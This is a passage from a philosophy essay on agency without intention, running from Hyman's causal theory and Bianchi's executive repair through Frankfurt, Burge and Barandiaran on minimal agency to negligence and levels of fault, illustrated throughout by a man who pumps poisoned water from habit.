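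I do not think the defender can answer this case by denying that the man at the pump is acting. He pushes harder if the handle sticks and tightens his grip if it is wet, unlike a man whose arm someone else has seized. *Habitual Actions and Intentionality* (Felletti 2023) calls habitual actions "non-intentional controlled actions", which describes him well, though it seems too broad for the coffee-maker and wrong for Sarah. This description is also compatible with the causal theory as a theory of intentional action. Davidson's accordion effect still applies, since the man poisoned the household because his pumping caused the poisoning, although the pumping was not intentional either.

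The dispute therefore depends on whether some of these actions are not intentional under any description, and so on how much an intention requires. The man's arm corrects for a stiff pump, so something in him is directed at moving the handle. If that is enough for an intention, he intends to move it, and the standard conception survives. It isn't enough by Bratman's tests, because the man doesn't plan how to pump, his pumping rules out no conflicting plan, and he makes no effort to continue once he notices. A defender who lowers the requirement to include him will also have to attribute intentions to many animals, and perhaps to any device that corrects its own movements towards a fixed result.

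## Agency as causing change: Hyman's theory

The man who pumps from habit is a hard case only for accounts that tie action to intention. John Hyman has developed the fullest alternative. He starts from a claim he defended with Maria Alvarez in 1998, that to act is to cause a change, whether or not the thing that causes it has a mind. He added a second claim in a 2014 article and his book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), to separate what a person does from what the person's heart, glands and neurons do.

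### Causing a change

Hyman explains that when Paul melts butter in a pan, Paul exercises an active power, the ability to melt butter, and the butter exercises a passive power, its liability to melt. Paul's action is his causing the butter to melt. The sun acts in the same sense if it melts the butter on the kitchen table.

Davidson gave up on explaining agency by causation alone. This need not be a problem for Hyman, because he aims to show how action, power, cause and change are related, not to define action in terms of simpler ideas.

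Alvarez and Hyman think the regress of causings that worried Davidson is a problem only for philosophers who, like Richard Taylor, hold that agents cause their actions. On Alvarez and Hyman's view, when a woman raises her arm, her action is her causing her arm to rise, and she doesn't have to cause that action as well.

Alvarez and Hyman call the arm's rising the "result" of the action, and the effects of the result its "consequences". If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, the trap's opening is a consequence of her pulling the lever and the result of her opening the trap. They hold that actions with different results are different actions, so Jessica performs two. By this count, the man at the pump performs one action when he moves the handle and another when he poisons the household.

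An agent can still cause a change when events inside it explain how the change happens. A chemist who describes the events by which acid corrodes metal explains how the acid is able to corrode it, but doesn't show that something else corrodes it. Alvarez and Hyman take the same view of the nerve signals involved when a person raises an arm.

### Failed attempts, unfinished actions and hired killers

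Some actions seem to have no result. In *Causing Things and Doing Things*, Steward (2014) considers a patient who tries to raise her leg after a spinal anaesthetic and finds that it does not move. If trying is acting, she has acted without causing the movement she tried to cause. Steward, who defends the causal view, answers that the attempt probably caused changes in the patient's nervous system. The patient does not know about these changes, but Steward thinks we also need evidence about how bodies work to show that a failed attempt is an action at all.

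Unfinished actions are harder for Hyman's theory to explain. In *Acts According to Hyman* (2018), Jennifer Hornsby questions whether his view is compatible with a good account of the progressive tense, the form of the verb in "he is filling the cistern". Suppose a neighbour stops the man after two strokes of the handle. He was filling the cistern, but it never became full, so he did not cause that result. Hyman could say that the man made the water rise a little, and that this was part of filling the cistern because it was leading towards a full cistern. But whether it was leading towards that result seems to depend on what the man was trying to do or, if a machine was pumping, on what the machine was for.

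In other cases, more than one agent causes the change. Bianchi (2024), in *Causers, Causes, and Doers*, discusses an objection that David-Hillel Ruben raised in 2018. A businesswoman hires a hitman, who kills her rival. Ruben says that both cause the death but only the hitman kills anyone, so killing can't simply be causing a death.

Hyman had already considered contract killings, and he accepts that the person who pays for one kills the victim. We say that Louis XIV built Versailles and that Stalin killed millions, although neither did it with his own hands. If someone insists that the businesswoman didn't "actually" kill her rival, they mean that she didn't do it personally.

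Bianchi distinguishes a cause from a causer. The death has many causes, and on some theories they include the manufacture of the gun and the Earth's gravity. A causer is a thing that produces a change, as people and objects do when they push, cut or burn something. Bianchi adds that the way an agent produces a change can matter to what the agent did, since kicking a ball and throwing it are different actions even if the ball follows the same path.

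This fits ordinary speech better than Hyman's answer, but it makes indirect harm harder to classify. The man at the pump never touches the people he poisons. If he produces their deaths through a pipe and a slow poison, it isn't obvious why the businesswoman doesn't produce a death through a hitman, unless the hitman's own choice makes the difference.

On this theory, the poison is also an agent, because it has the power to make people ill and exercises it. Alvarez and Hyman hold that several agents can perform one action together, and that actions with the same result are the same action. Taken literally, these claims imply that the man and the poison jointly perform a single killing, though Alvarez and Hyman may have meant the second claim to apply only to the actions of a single agent.

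### From a university to a person

Alvarez and Hyman saw that they needed to distinguish the events in a person's body that the person causes from those that only parts of the person cause. When someone raises an arm, events in the brain cause the arm to rise. Alvarez and Hyman doubted that the person causes these brain events and thought it more likely that parts of the person do. They could not decide whether the person causes the muscle contractions.

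A man pumps water and his heart pumps blood. By Hyman's first claim, both are actions. Hyman's second claim is meant to explain why only pumping the water is the man's action. According to Bianchi, Hyman treats a complex agent as a kind of team and asks how its parts work together.

Hyman begins with institutions because people design them and so know how they work. A university has the power to award degrees, which none of its lecturers, exam boards or offices has. It exercises this power only when they use their own powers in a coordinated way. Functional integration, in which parts with different roles work together, explains how the university can do something that no part of it can do. There is therefore no need to find one part, such as the rector, that awards degrees on behalf of the rest.

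A swarm of honeybees can choose a new home, although nobody designed the swarm and no bee leads it. Scouts inspect hollow trees and other cavities, then return and dance to advertise what they have found. They dance longer for better sites, which recruits more scouts, and once enough bees have gathered at one site, the swarm prepares to move there. Most scouts have seen only one site, so the swarm as a whole makes the comparison, rather than any single bee. Hyman reserves the term "non-aggregative" for powers like this one, which depend on teamwork. The swarm's power to bend a branch doesn't qualify, because it comes only from the bees' combined weight.

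Hyman moves from groups to single organisms with the example of the spider, which Harry Frankfurt had already used to argue that people are not the only agents. A spider has special parts for some of its activities, such as silk glands for spinning. But spinning, hunting and mating all require it to respond to its surroundings, and mostly to moving targets, so its senses and movements have to work together. Hyman suggests that the movements this produces are the spider's own. This integration explains why the spider, rather than one of its parts, catches the fly, even though a gland supplies the poison.

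People also have intellectual and emotional lives, so for them Hyman replaces the sensory system with the cognitive system, using "cognitive" in psychologists' broad sense. An action belongs to a human being as a whole only when it results from the integrated working of the cognitive and motor systems. By "integrated", he means that the systems interact and that the function of their interaction is to serve the whole organism's ends. Walking qualifies, unlike a heartbeat. Ducking to avoid a blow, talking in one's sleep and crying out in pain also qualify, and Hyman offers these last three as proof that intention is not the mark of human agency.

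Buckareff (2016), in a review of *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, is unconvinced by these examples. He thinks a spider may have some state that plays the role of an intention, even if the spider does not represent it as one, and he doubts that murmuring in one's sleep is an action at all. But if a spider can have an intention, then having one requires so little that the habitual pumper's arm can have one too, and intention will do little to distinguish what he meant to do from what he did.

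### Doing sums in one's head

Bianchi accepts the general approach but argues that Hyman draws the boundary of agency in the wrong place. Someone who silently does a long calculation, or works out that an argument fails, is surely doing something, even though she need not move or use her motor system.

Some evidence supports the other side. Psychologists have detected slight contractions in the speech muscles of people who imagine speaking, and people with Parkinson's disease are slow to imagine movements as well as to make them. Bianchi replies that the motor activity may be only a by-product of the thinking. He adds that people with apraxia, a disorder of motor planning, do not necessarily have trouble with concepts, and that most of the studies concern thoughts about movement, so they are weak evidence about thoughts of justice or patience.

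The last reply is weaker than it looks, because people often think about justice in silent words, which may engage the speech system. But Bianchi needs only some mental actions that do not depend on the motor system, and arithmetic done by a completely paralysed person would be an example. Hyman could also reply that he never meant his theory to cover thinking. In "Three Fallacies about Action", he sets aside the question of whether running through a tune in one's head is an action. This reply would protect the theory from the counterexample, but the theory would then leave out much of what people do.

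The obvious amendment would count far too many things as mental actions. It drops the motor system and requires only that a mental action result from the integrated working of the cognitive system and the metabolic processes that sustain it. When someone looks at a red ball, the brain binds the colour and the shape into a single object, but nobody would call this something the person does. When a friend's remark upsets her, her cognitive system has to interpret the remark, so becoming upset would count as her action, although it is a standard example of something that other people do to us. Bianchi points out that fear of a snake is a problem even for Hyman's original version, since it involves both cognitive and motor processes.

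Hyman could reply that all these are actions, but not voluntary ones. However, he recommended integration partly because it matches how people ordinarily think about agency, and this reply would give up much of that advantage.

### The executive repair

Bianchi's proposed solution is that an action belongs to the whole person when it results from the executive system's integration of the other systems. Psychologists use "executive functions" for the processes that hold information in working memory, suppress distractions and unwanted responses, and switch from one task to another. Someone looking for a robin in a tree, for example, uses these functions to keep an image of a robin in mind, ignore the traffic and move her eyes from branch to branch.

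This deals well with the cases that prompted it. Silent arithmetic needs working memory, so it counts. Binding colour to shape does not, on Bianchi's account, involve the executive system, and neither do heartbeats or knee reflexes, so none of these count.

The repair is less convincing for the automatic actions that Hyman wanted to include. Bianchi illustrates ducking with a boxer who is already watching his opponent and suppressing the urge to shut his eyes. A passenger who sways with the train and straightens up again while absorbed in a book is a harder case, because her executive functions are busy with the book. Bianchi says that executive functions also coordinate adjustments like hers, but the boxer example does not show this.

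Variant 5 is harder still. The man's working memory is occupied with other thoughts, and the system that should have suppressed his old routine has failed. Bianchi notes that habitual actions usually mix automatic and executive processes, and perhaps some executive process directs the man's eyes to the handle. But if that is enough, it is hard to exclude fear of a snake, which also holds a person's attention and readies the legs to run. If more is required, the pumping belongs to a part of the man, like his heartbeat, even though he pushes harder when the handle sticks.

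Bianchi denies that he has covertly reintroduced intention. He argues that many executive processes are unconscious, and that even if every human action came from an intention, the intention would not necessarily be what made it the person's action. Hyman similarly argues that even if everything people did were selfish, selfishness would not be what made it action. The reply is fair, but executive functions include setting goals, planning and suppressing rival responses, which is much of what Bratman says intentions do. Intention and bodily integration are most clearly separate in the habitual pumper, and on a strict reading of the repair, he is not the agent of his pumping.

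Bianchi's repair also doesn't cover all of Hyman's examples. A university may have an executive, but a swarm does not. Bianchi accepts that leaderless groups, such as an anarchist commune, would need a different account, and he sees distinguishing them from hierarchical groups as a strength of his view. He cites evidence of something like an executive system in some birds and in crocodilians, but whether a spider has one remains in doubt. Hyman's version better explains what the four examples have in common, while Bianchi's better explains which thoughts are a person's own doing.

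### The four dimensions of agency

If agency requires so little, philosophers need other concepts for the purposes that "action" had served. Hyman sorts these concepts into four dimensions. The table shows how they apply to the man who pumps from habit.

| Dimension | Main concepts | Question about the man | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Agent, power, causation | Did he poison the household? | Yes |
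| Psychological | Desire, aim, intention | Did he intend to pump? | No |
| Ethical | Voluntariness, choice | Did he pump voluntarily? | No, because he did not realise he was pumping |
| Intellectual | Reason, knowledge, belief | Could reasons have guided him? | Yes, once he noticed |

In *Replies to My Critics* (2018), Hyman argues that the traditional idea of the will merged the different dimensions of agency, so that philosophers confused very different problems or assumed they had the same solution. An act of will was supposed to explain what makes a movement mine, what makes it intentional and what makes me answerable for it. Hyman thinks philosophers kept equating these dimensions after they stopped believing in acts of will.

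Hyman traces part of the confusion to John Locke. Locke thought that when one billiard ball hits another, it only passes on motion it received from elsewhere, so we never see matter producing motion. He thought we find real production only in ourselves, when we move our limbs by willing. Hyman replies that human bodies obey the conservation of energy just as billiard balls do. If passing on energy does not count as producing motion, people do not produce it either, and only a miracle would be an action. Locke could exempt voluntary action from his argument only because he did not yet see human beings as fully part of nature.

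Duress shows why it is useful to separate the dimensions of agency. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint moves his own arm and does so intentionally, so it is hard to see how the threat has overpowered his will. A review for lawyers in Jotwell credits Hyman with turning duress from a psychological question into an ethical one. On this view, duress depends on whether the threat was improper, so there is no need to look for a defect in how the man's mind controlled his hand.

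### Should the flood count?

On Hyman's theory, the man who pumps from habit, the controller and the flood all poison the household. The theory is therefore open to Ferrero's objection that the broad sense of "agency" loses the distinction between doing something and merely being part of what happens.

Hyman starts with the meanings of verbs. A cook grinds meat and a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, and "grind" means the same in both sentences. If we hear that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square, we assume that he was wearing clothes, but "walked" doesn't mean that, and we don't assume it about a cat that walked across the garden. Similarly, we usually assume that someone who builds a shed intends to, but intention is not part of what "build" means. Some verbs do include a state of mind or a wrong, such as "murder", so we say that sharks kill people but not that they murder them. Saying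 that the flood poisoned the household is therefore neither metaphorical nor superstitious, and Hyman sees no intellectual advantage in confining "agent" to beings with intentions.

Hyman also distinguishes causing harm from having to answer for it. In 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 14 miles to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law, and a court acquitted him after his lawyers argued that he had been sleepwalking. In *The Roots of Responsibility*, Hyman (2022) has no doubt that Parks caused her death. He defines responsibility as an obligation to account for what one did, which makes sense only for someone who could recognise reasons and be guided by them. Such a person is then liable to blame or punishment if the account contains no adequate excuse. The habitual pumper can give an account of what he did, unlike a flood or a simple controller, although "I wasn't thinking" may or may not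 excuse him.

This makes harm easier to describe clearly. An investigator can establish that the controller poisoned the household without first deciding whether it has a mind, and can then ask what it aimed at, if anything, and who should answer for the deaths. But Ferrero's objection to Hyman's first claim still stands, because the claim doesn't help anyone looking for a sense of agency that doesn't require intention but still excludes floods.

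The second claim is more helpful. The flood has no distinct parts that work together, and each litre carries its share of the poison. A typical controller has a float that senses the water level, a circuit that compares it with a set level and a switch that starts the motor. Together they keep the cistern full, which none of them could do alone, so the controller as a whole does the pumping. Engineers gave the parts their functions, but this is no objection, since people also gave the offices of a university theirs. The same reasoning could apply to more complicated software, including agents built on language models.

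Integration is still a rather weak test. Suppose a clock replaces the float and starts the motor at six every morning, whether the cistern is empty or overflowing. The clock, the switch and the motor have different functions and work together, so Hyman's general model seems to count this controller as a complex agent too. Yet unlike the controller with the float, it does not respond to how much water there is.

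## Goal-directed behaviour in animals and simple organisms

The controller with the float, unlike the one with the clock, behaves as if it had a goal. Several philosophers think that goal-directedness separates agents from mere causes, and that a creature can be goal-directed without having intentions. In *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. She asks what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to count as agency.

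### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt compares a spider that moves its legs to cross the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same way because a boy has tied strings to them. The spider is active when it walks and passive when the boy moves it. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast as the one between raising your arm and having someone else lift it. Whatever explains the contrast must therefore apply to spiders too. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

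1. Spiders do some things, and other things merely happen to them.
2. The contrast between doing and happening is the same in human lives.
3. Spiders have no intentions.
4. So intention does not explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intention does not explain the contrast in humans (from 2 and 4).

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. The lecturer once told students that intentions play no role in explaining what spiders do, but later added "oops!" to the notes. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* reconsiders the claim, citing research on spider cognition. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, can reach its prey by a detour that takes the prey out of sight, which looks somewhat like planning. If *Portia* does have intentions, Frankfurt could use a simpler animal as his example.

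The lecturer thinks premise 2 is the best one to attack. A defender of the standard conception could say that human action is a different kind of thing from a spider's walking. This would block Frankfurt's conclusion about humans, but premises 1 and 3 would still imply that some agents have no intentions. To avoid that, the defender has to say that creatures without intentions never do anything.

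Frankfurt holds that an action is a movement under the agent's guidance. As Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, behaviour is purposive on this view when adjustments would compensate for forces that interfere with it, and when whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. For example, if a pebble tips a spider sideways, the spider shifts its weight and walks on. The pebble explains why the spider tipped but not why it recovered, so some further mechanism must have produced the recovery.

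The adjustments do not have to happen. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. Frankfurt thinks the driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene.

People do not themselves guide some of their purposive movements, such as breathing, and Frankfurt says little about when guidance belongs to the agent. A movement can't count as guided by the agent just because something guides it, since a web guides a spider's steps and a road guides a driver.

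Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* shows that the problem arises within a single animal. A jumping spider guides its legs as it walks towards its prey, but not when they contract on contact with a toxic substance, even though both movements come from inside the spider. Buehler conjectures that guidance belongs to the whole individual when some central structure coordinates its capacities. In primates, he identifies this structure with the executive system, as Bianchi does for humans. Buehler thinks that in other animals it need not be an executive system, or even a psychological one, but he does not claim to have shown what it is in a spider.

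### Burge's primitive agency

Tyler Burge extends agency much further, to single-celled organisms such as amoebae and paramecia. He set out his account of "primitive agency" in a 2009 paper and in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). On his view, agency does not require mental representation, and creatures could act before any of them could perceive or think.

Pollon (2019) examines Burge's account in *Agency in the Natural World*. Burge starts from examples such as eating, swimming and mating, which he thinks are active whichever creature does them. In each case, the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way that normally helps it to survive and reproduce, and the behaviour comes from the organism's "central behavioral capacities".

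When a paramecium eats, it turns its body so that its gullet faces the food. Burge counts the eating and the turning as the paramecium's own behaviour, but attributes the widening of the gullet only to a subsystem. He doesn't count proteins passing through the membrane as behaviour at all. Shivering keeps an animal warm and sneezing clears its airways. Burge regards both as behaviour of the whole animal, but as passive, because they do not normally come from central capacities.

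Pollon objects that Burge never explains what central capacities are in a cell. In larger animals, Burge roughly equates central processes with those that the central nervous system controls, but a paramecium has no nervous system. The criterion also gives the wrong result for mammals, since it counts shivering as action because the brain controls it. Pollon argues that on any straightforward biological reading, all behaviour counts as action. If Burge adjusts the criterion to fit his examples, it relies on the mental representations he wanted to do without.

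Burge could reply that he offers examples and a rough guide, and that science will discover what the examples have in common. Pollon thinks this makes the account trivial, because no discovery could count against it. That seems too harsh, since people could identify gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But if Burge offers only examples and a rough guide, his account gives little help with an unfamiliar case such as the pump controller.

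Pollon proposes that basic agents move to the best overall place for their competing needs. *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean, typically rises to feed at night and sinks by day, when fish could see it near the surface. Biologists can test whether an organism makes trade-offs like this, which gives the proposal an advantage over Burge's account. However, Pollon distinguishes agency from other behaviour by movement from place to place. Taken literally, this criterion would exclude a man who stands still and works a pump.

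### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to specify what kind of organisation makes something an agent. They object that most definitions use words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them, and they propose three conditions for minimal agency.

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making and repairing its own boundary, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them.

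Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be an active source of its dealings with its environment. This is difficult to define. It can't be a matter of which side supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it be a matter of which side has more influence at each moment, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by the system's ability to change the conditions of the interaction:

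> dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
>
> dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
>
> Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment. In the top two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, so these equations alone do not distinguish an agent. Q stands for the conditions that govern how the system and environment affect each other, and p for the conditions that the system can alter. In the bottom equation, the system's own state determines a change in p during some period T. The diver's muscles take her off the rock, and from then on gravity moves her just as it would if she had slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as part of the interaction, so the equations do not yet give an objective test.

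Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a norm that it can meet or fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't such a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to obey it. The norm must also come from the system's own organisation, and not just from an observer who judges how well the system is doing.

The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

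| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

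Suppose an *Escherichia coli* bacterium is swimming in water that has more sugar at one end. Its metabolism produces the molecules it consists of, including its membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolic reactions together. None of these processes would last long without the others. This network of processes makes the bacterium an individual. The sugar outside doesn't depend on the network, so it isn't part of the bacterium.

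The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. When they all turn one way, it swims fairly straight. When some of them reverse, it tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. If the sugar concentration has been rising over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so it swims for longer when it happens to be heading towards the sugar. Over time, this takes it to where there is more sugar. The bacterium is an active source of the interaction because it changes how it moves through the sugar, whereas a dead one would only drift.

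None of this requires the bacterium to represent where the sugar is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own position. It registers only a concentration that changes over time, whereas we see a gradient in space.

The norm comes from what the bacterium needs to survive. If it ends up where there is no food, its metabolism eventually stops and it breaks down. It can therefore fail by a standard that does not depend on anyone else's purposes.

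*E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to the chemical rather than the benefit, so swimming may be only indirectly connected to staying alive. Barandiaran and colleagues limit their example to chemotaxis (movement along a chemical gradient) that depends on metabolism. They leave open how to classify useful mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism, as a reflex does. The most familiar form of bacterial swimming may therefore be a less clear case of agency than their table suggests.

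A sceptic could also say that biochemistry explains how the bacterium swims and natural selection explains why it has the mechanism, which leaves nothing for agency to explain. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires a scientific account of agency to show both where agency fits among causes and that explanations cannot do without it. Accounts based on self-maintenance do well on the first requirement, since they describe an ordinary physical organisation, but less well on the second. Their best defence is probably that knowing an organism's goal lets us predict how it will respond to interference, even if we don't know the mechanism.

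### Thermostats and borrowed goals

A thermostat's behaviour meets Frankfurt's test for being purposive. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heating. The open window explains why the room cooled, but we need the thermostat to explain why the heating came on. This isn't enough to make the thermostat an agent, because Frankfurt also requires the agent itself to guide the behaviour.

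The thermostat does not meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. Its parts work together, but they do not produce or sustain one another, and its norm comes from whoever set the dial. If an electrician wires it backwards so that it heats a hot room, it fails by the householder's standards, but the thermostat itself is not harmed. Likewise, the float controller regulates the water level, but the purpose of keeping the cistern full is the owner's.

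The difference can't be only that the goal came from someone else. Shepherds breed and train dogs to herd sheep, and the dogs still have herding as a goal of their own. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's goals too. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the important difference is that the bacterium's continued existence depends on what it does. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low comes closer to meeting this condition. But a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year, whereas a bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to survive.

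However, self-maintenance does not seem to explain every goal. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Stinging is clearly something the bee does, and it is directed at an intruder, but it doesn't keep the bee alive. If the sting counts as self-maintenance because it helps to maintain the colony, it is unclear why the bee is the agent and not the colony. It seems better to treat self-maintenance as one way, possibly among others, for a goal to be an organism's own.

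Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes that sustain one another in an agent could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Metabolism is typical of known minimal agents and provides the clearest example, but their definition does not require it. This conflicts with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, according to which they require metabolic self-maintenance and artificial systems therefore lack even minimal agency on their view. Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still treats agency as a form of organised autonomy that extends from protocells to humans. Whether any AI system has a suitable organisation is a separate question.

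If habits can sustain themselves, that might help explain the case of the man who pumps from habit. Pumping each morning strengthens the habit, which makes him pump again. Perhaps the habit also supplies a norm, which would explain why he pushes harder when the handle sticks, although he does not intend to pump. But it would still be unclear whether the norm belongs to the man or only to the habit. Frankfurt had the same difficulty in saying when guidance belongs to the agent.

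### Agency without mental representation

People readily see minds where there are none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that viewers described simple animated shapes as if they had desires and intentions. So it may seem natural to say a bacterium "wants" sugar, but that is poor evidence that the bacterium represents anything. Kim Sterelny has argued that drives sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do, and a drive need not have any representational content.

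Non-intentional agency requires only the weakest of three claims about agency without representation, which is that some non-human agents have no representational states. The bacterium supports this claim, and so does the paramecium if Burge is right. A stronger claim is that much human action needs no representation either. Its defenders argue that an improvising jazz musician responds to the other players too quickly and fluently to represent each note. Critics reply, as they do about habits, that automatic routines carry out the musician's wider intentions. The most radical claim is that no agency needs representation. This is hard to believe of someone planning next year's holiday, because the holiday doesn't exist yet and so can't guide the planning directly.

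Some recent accounts set a higher minimum for agency. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, accepts that hogweed does things, such as burning and scarring people, but does not count it as an agent. He links action to control. Engineers and biologists attribute control to any system with goal-states and processes that drive it towards them, and Shepherd accepts that such a system may not be an agent. On his account, an agent exercises control only if it has a mental state that represents something as to be done and moves the agent towards doing it. The state must also belong to the agent and not to a subsystem, which excludes the early stages of visual processing.

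Shepherd leaves open whether only intentions qualify or whether urges and even pains do too. Many animals could therefore be agents on his view, but a bacterium that represents nothing does not exercise control as an agent. Later in the book, he suggests that to be an agent is essentially to have a structure that makes it appropriate to apply standards of behaviour, at least some of which the system can meet. How simple an agent can be on this account depends on which standards count.

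*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) requires an agent to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. *E. coli* apparently fails this test, because it only compares present conditions with those of the recent past. *Portia* might pass when it chooses a detour.

These stricter requirements for agency mark real differences between creatures. But if we reserve "agent" for creatures that represent goals or model alternatives, we still need a way to distinguish a bacterium from a flood, and having a goal is the obvious candidate.

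### Failure, side effect and function

A system with a goal can cause harm in three ways. It may fail to reach the goal, as when the controller's float sticks, the pump keeps running and the cistern overflows through the ceiling. It may reach the goal but damage something else in the process. Bacteria in the mouth, for example, feed on sugar and release acid that dissolves tooth enamel. Finally, the behaviour's function may be to cause damage, as when a viper injects venom into a mouse.

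A trait's function, such as that of venom, is distinct from an organism's goal. On the "selected effects" account, which Desmond and Huneman describe, natural selection explains biological functions. Venom has the function of disabling prey because that effect helped the snake's ancestors survive and reproduce. On the rival "agential" approach, biologists have to refer to the goals of whole organisms to understand their behaviour. The snake's goal is presumably to eat, and disabling the mouse is a means to it. A trait can have a function even if the organism has no goals. For example, if hogweed's sap evolved to deter animals, then burning them is its function, even if the plant is not an agent.

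We can often tell these harms apart by asking whether the system would change its behaviour to cause the harm if something prevented it. If a dentist coats the enamel so that acid can't reach it, the bacteria go on feeding as before. If the mouse escapes the first strike, the viper may strike again. This resembles Bratman's test of whether a bomber would follow the children to another building, but it does not require the viper to have plans. Computer scientists have developed a similar causal test for agents.

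The distinction also affects how to prevent the harm. A more reliable float would prevent the overflow, but it would make the poisoning more certain, because the controller poisons the household by keeping the cistern full. Preventing this kind of harm requires changing the goal or adding a constraint, such as a sensor that stops the pump when it detects poison.

But the classification depends on how we describe the goal. The poisoning is a side effect if the controller's goal is to keep the cistern full, but a failure if its goal is to supply drinking water. The float responds only to the water level, while the owner wanted water that people could drink. With designed systems, we therefore need to say whose goal we mean before we can say what kind of harm occurred. A similar question arises with bacteria that swim towards a chemical they can't eat. They succeed if the goal is to reach the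 chemical and fail if it is to find food.

A flood cannot cause harm in any of these ways. Gravity and the shape of the ground explain both why a wall holds the water back and why the water flows around it and continues downhill. The flood therefore has no independent mechanism of the kind Frankfurt requires, although it may seem to have a goal. Without a goal, it doesn't fail when a barrier holds, and damage to a house isn't a side effect of its succeeding at something. The damage has no function either, unless someone released the water for a purpose, and then the purpose is that person's.

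The category of unintended harm groups together cases that these distinctions separate. If a viper has no intentions, the harm it does to a mouse is unintended, just like the harm that mouth bacteria do to a tooth. But the viper's behaviour is directed at the mouse, while the bacteria's is not directed at the tooth. For agents without intentions, we therefore have to ask whether the harm was part of the goal or a means to it, as well as whether anyone intended it.

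We cannot tell from an agent's goal alone whether it foresees the harm it causes. Two men may each pump poisoned water into a household's cistern, one knowing about the poison but working for his pay, the other knowing nothing about it. Both succeed in filling the cistern, and both poison the household as a side effect, but only the first expects the deaths. To describe that difference, we need to know what each man believes about the water.

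## Negligence, slips and omissions

Like the man in variant 3, the man in variant 4 believes that the water is clean and that he is filling a cistern. But a notice on the pump house says that the water is poisoned, and he has walked past it without reading it. Most people would blame him for the deaths, but not the man in variant 3, who had no notice to read. Neither man intended or foresaw any harm, so the difference in blame can't come from what they wanted or expected.

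In *Negligence*, Amaya places negligence between intentional wrongdoing and mere accident. In his example, Annie invites a friend with a peanut allergy to lunch and fries the chicken in peanut oil. If she remembers the allergy and hopes for the best, she is reckless. If her roommate has refilled the olive oil bottle with peanut oil and she has no reason to suspect it, she is not at fault. She is negligent if she forgot the allergy, if it didn't occur to her that peanut oil contains peanuts, or if she failed to check a bottle that her roommate had often refilled this way before. In each negligent version, she had the information she needed or could easily have got it, but she did not use it.

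### Levels of fault

American criminal lawyers often grade fault by the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The table applies the Code's four levels of fault to a death and adds strict liability, which requires no fault.

| Level | The person's relation to the death | At the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | Variant 1 |
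| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of causing it | Variant 2 |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | A man who reads the notice, thinks it may be out of date and pumps anyway |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Variant 4 |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant | Variant 3, if a law imposes it |

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross departure from the way a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A brief lapse might therefore make the man in variant 4 liable to pay damages without making him a criminal.

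The Code classes both purposeful and knowing killings as murder, so the man who pumps for his pay would be guilty of the same offence whether he intended a death or only foresaw it. A reckless killing is usually manslaughter, and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide.

Whether the man who pumps from habit is negligent depends on why he promised to leave the pump alone. If he promised because a neighbour suspected the water, he should have been aware of the risk and is probably negligent. If he promised so that the paint on the handle could dry, he is no more at fault for the deaths than the man in variant 3. He can't escape liability by pointing out that he didn't intend to pump. The Code requires a voluntary act, but a movement counts as voluntary if it comes from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

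Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are states of mind, but a negligent man is unaware of the risk he creates. The man in variant 3 is unaware too, so we need a standard for what each of them should have noticed to tell the two apart.

### The case for letting the negligent off

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people are blameless for many of the harms we call negligent. They begin with a familiar idea, which Philosophy, et cetera (2009) illustrates with an example. If you poison a guest because someone secretly put arsenic in your sugar bowl, it isn't your fault, but it is if you routinely store arsenic in unlabelled sugar bowls. In both cases you don't know you are serving arsenic, so your blame in the second must come from how you stored it.

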